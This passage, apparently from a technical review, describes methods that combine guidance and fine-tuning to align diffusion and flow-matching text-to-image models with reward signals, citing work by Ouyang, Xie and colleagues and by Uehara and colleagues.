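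Guidance and training can also be combined. In *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a small network to estimate h, as in Doob's matching, but add a penalty that keeps its gradient close to the one that preferred images imply. For one-step image generation, they report results comparable to those of fine-tuned models with at least 60 percent less computation. Uehara and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model to imitate a guided sampler, which avoids the extra computation of guidance in later use. They also recommend guiding the fine-tuned model when the reward is accurate, because training may not capture everything the reward measures.
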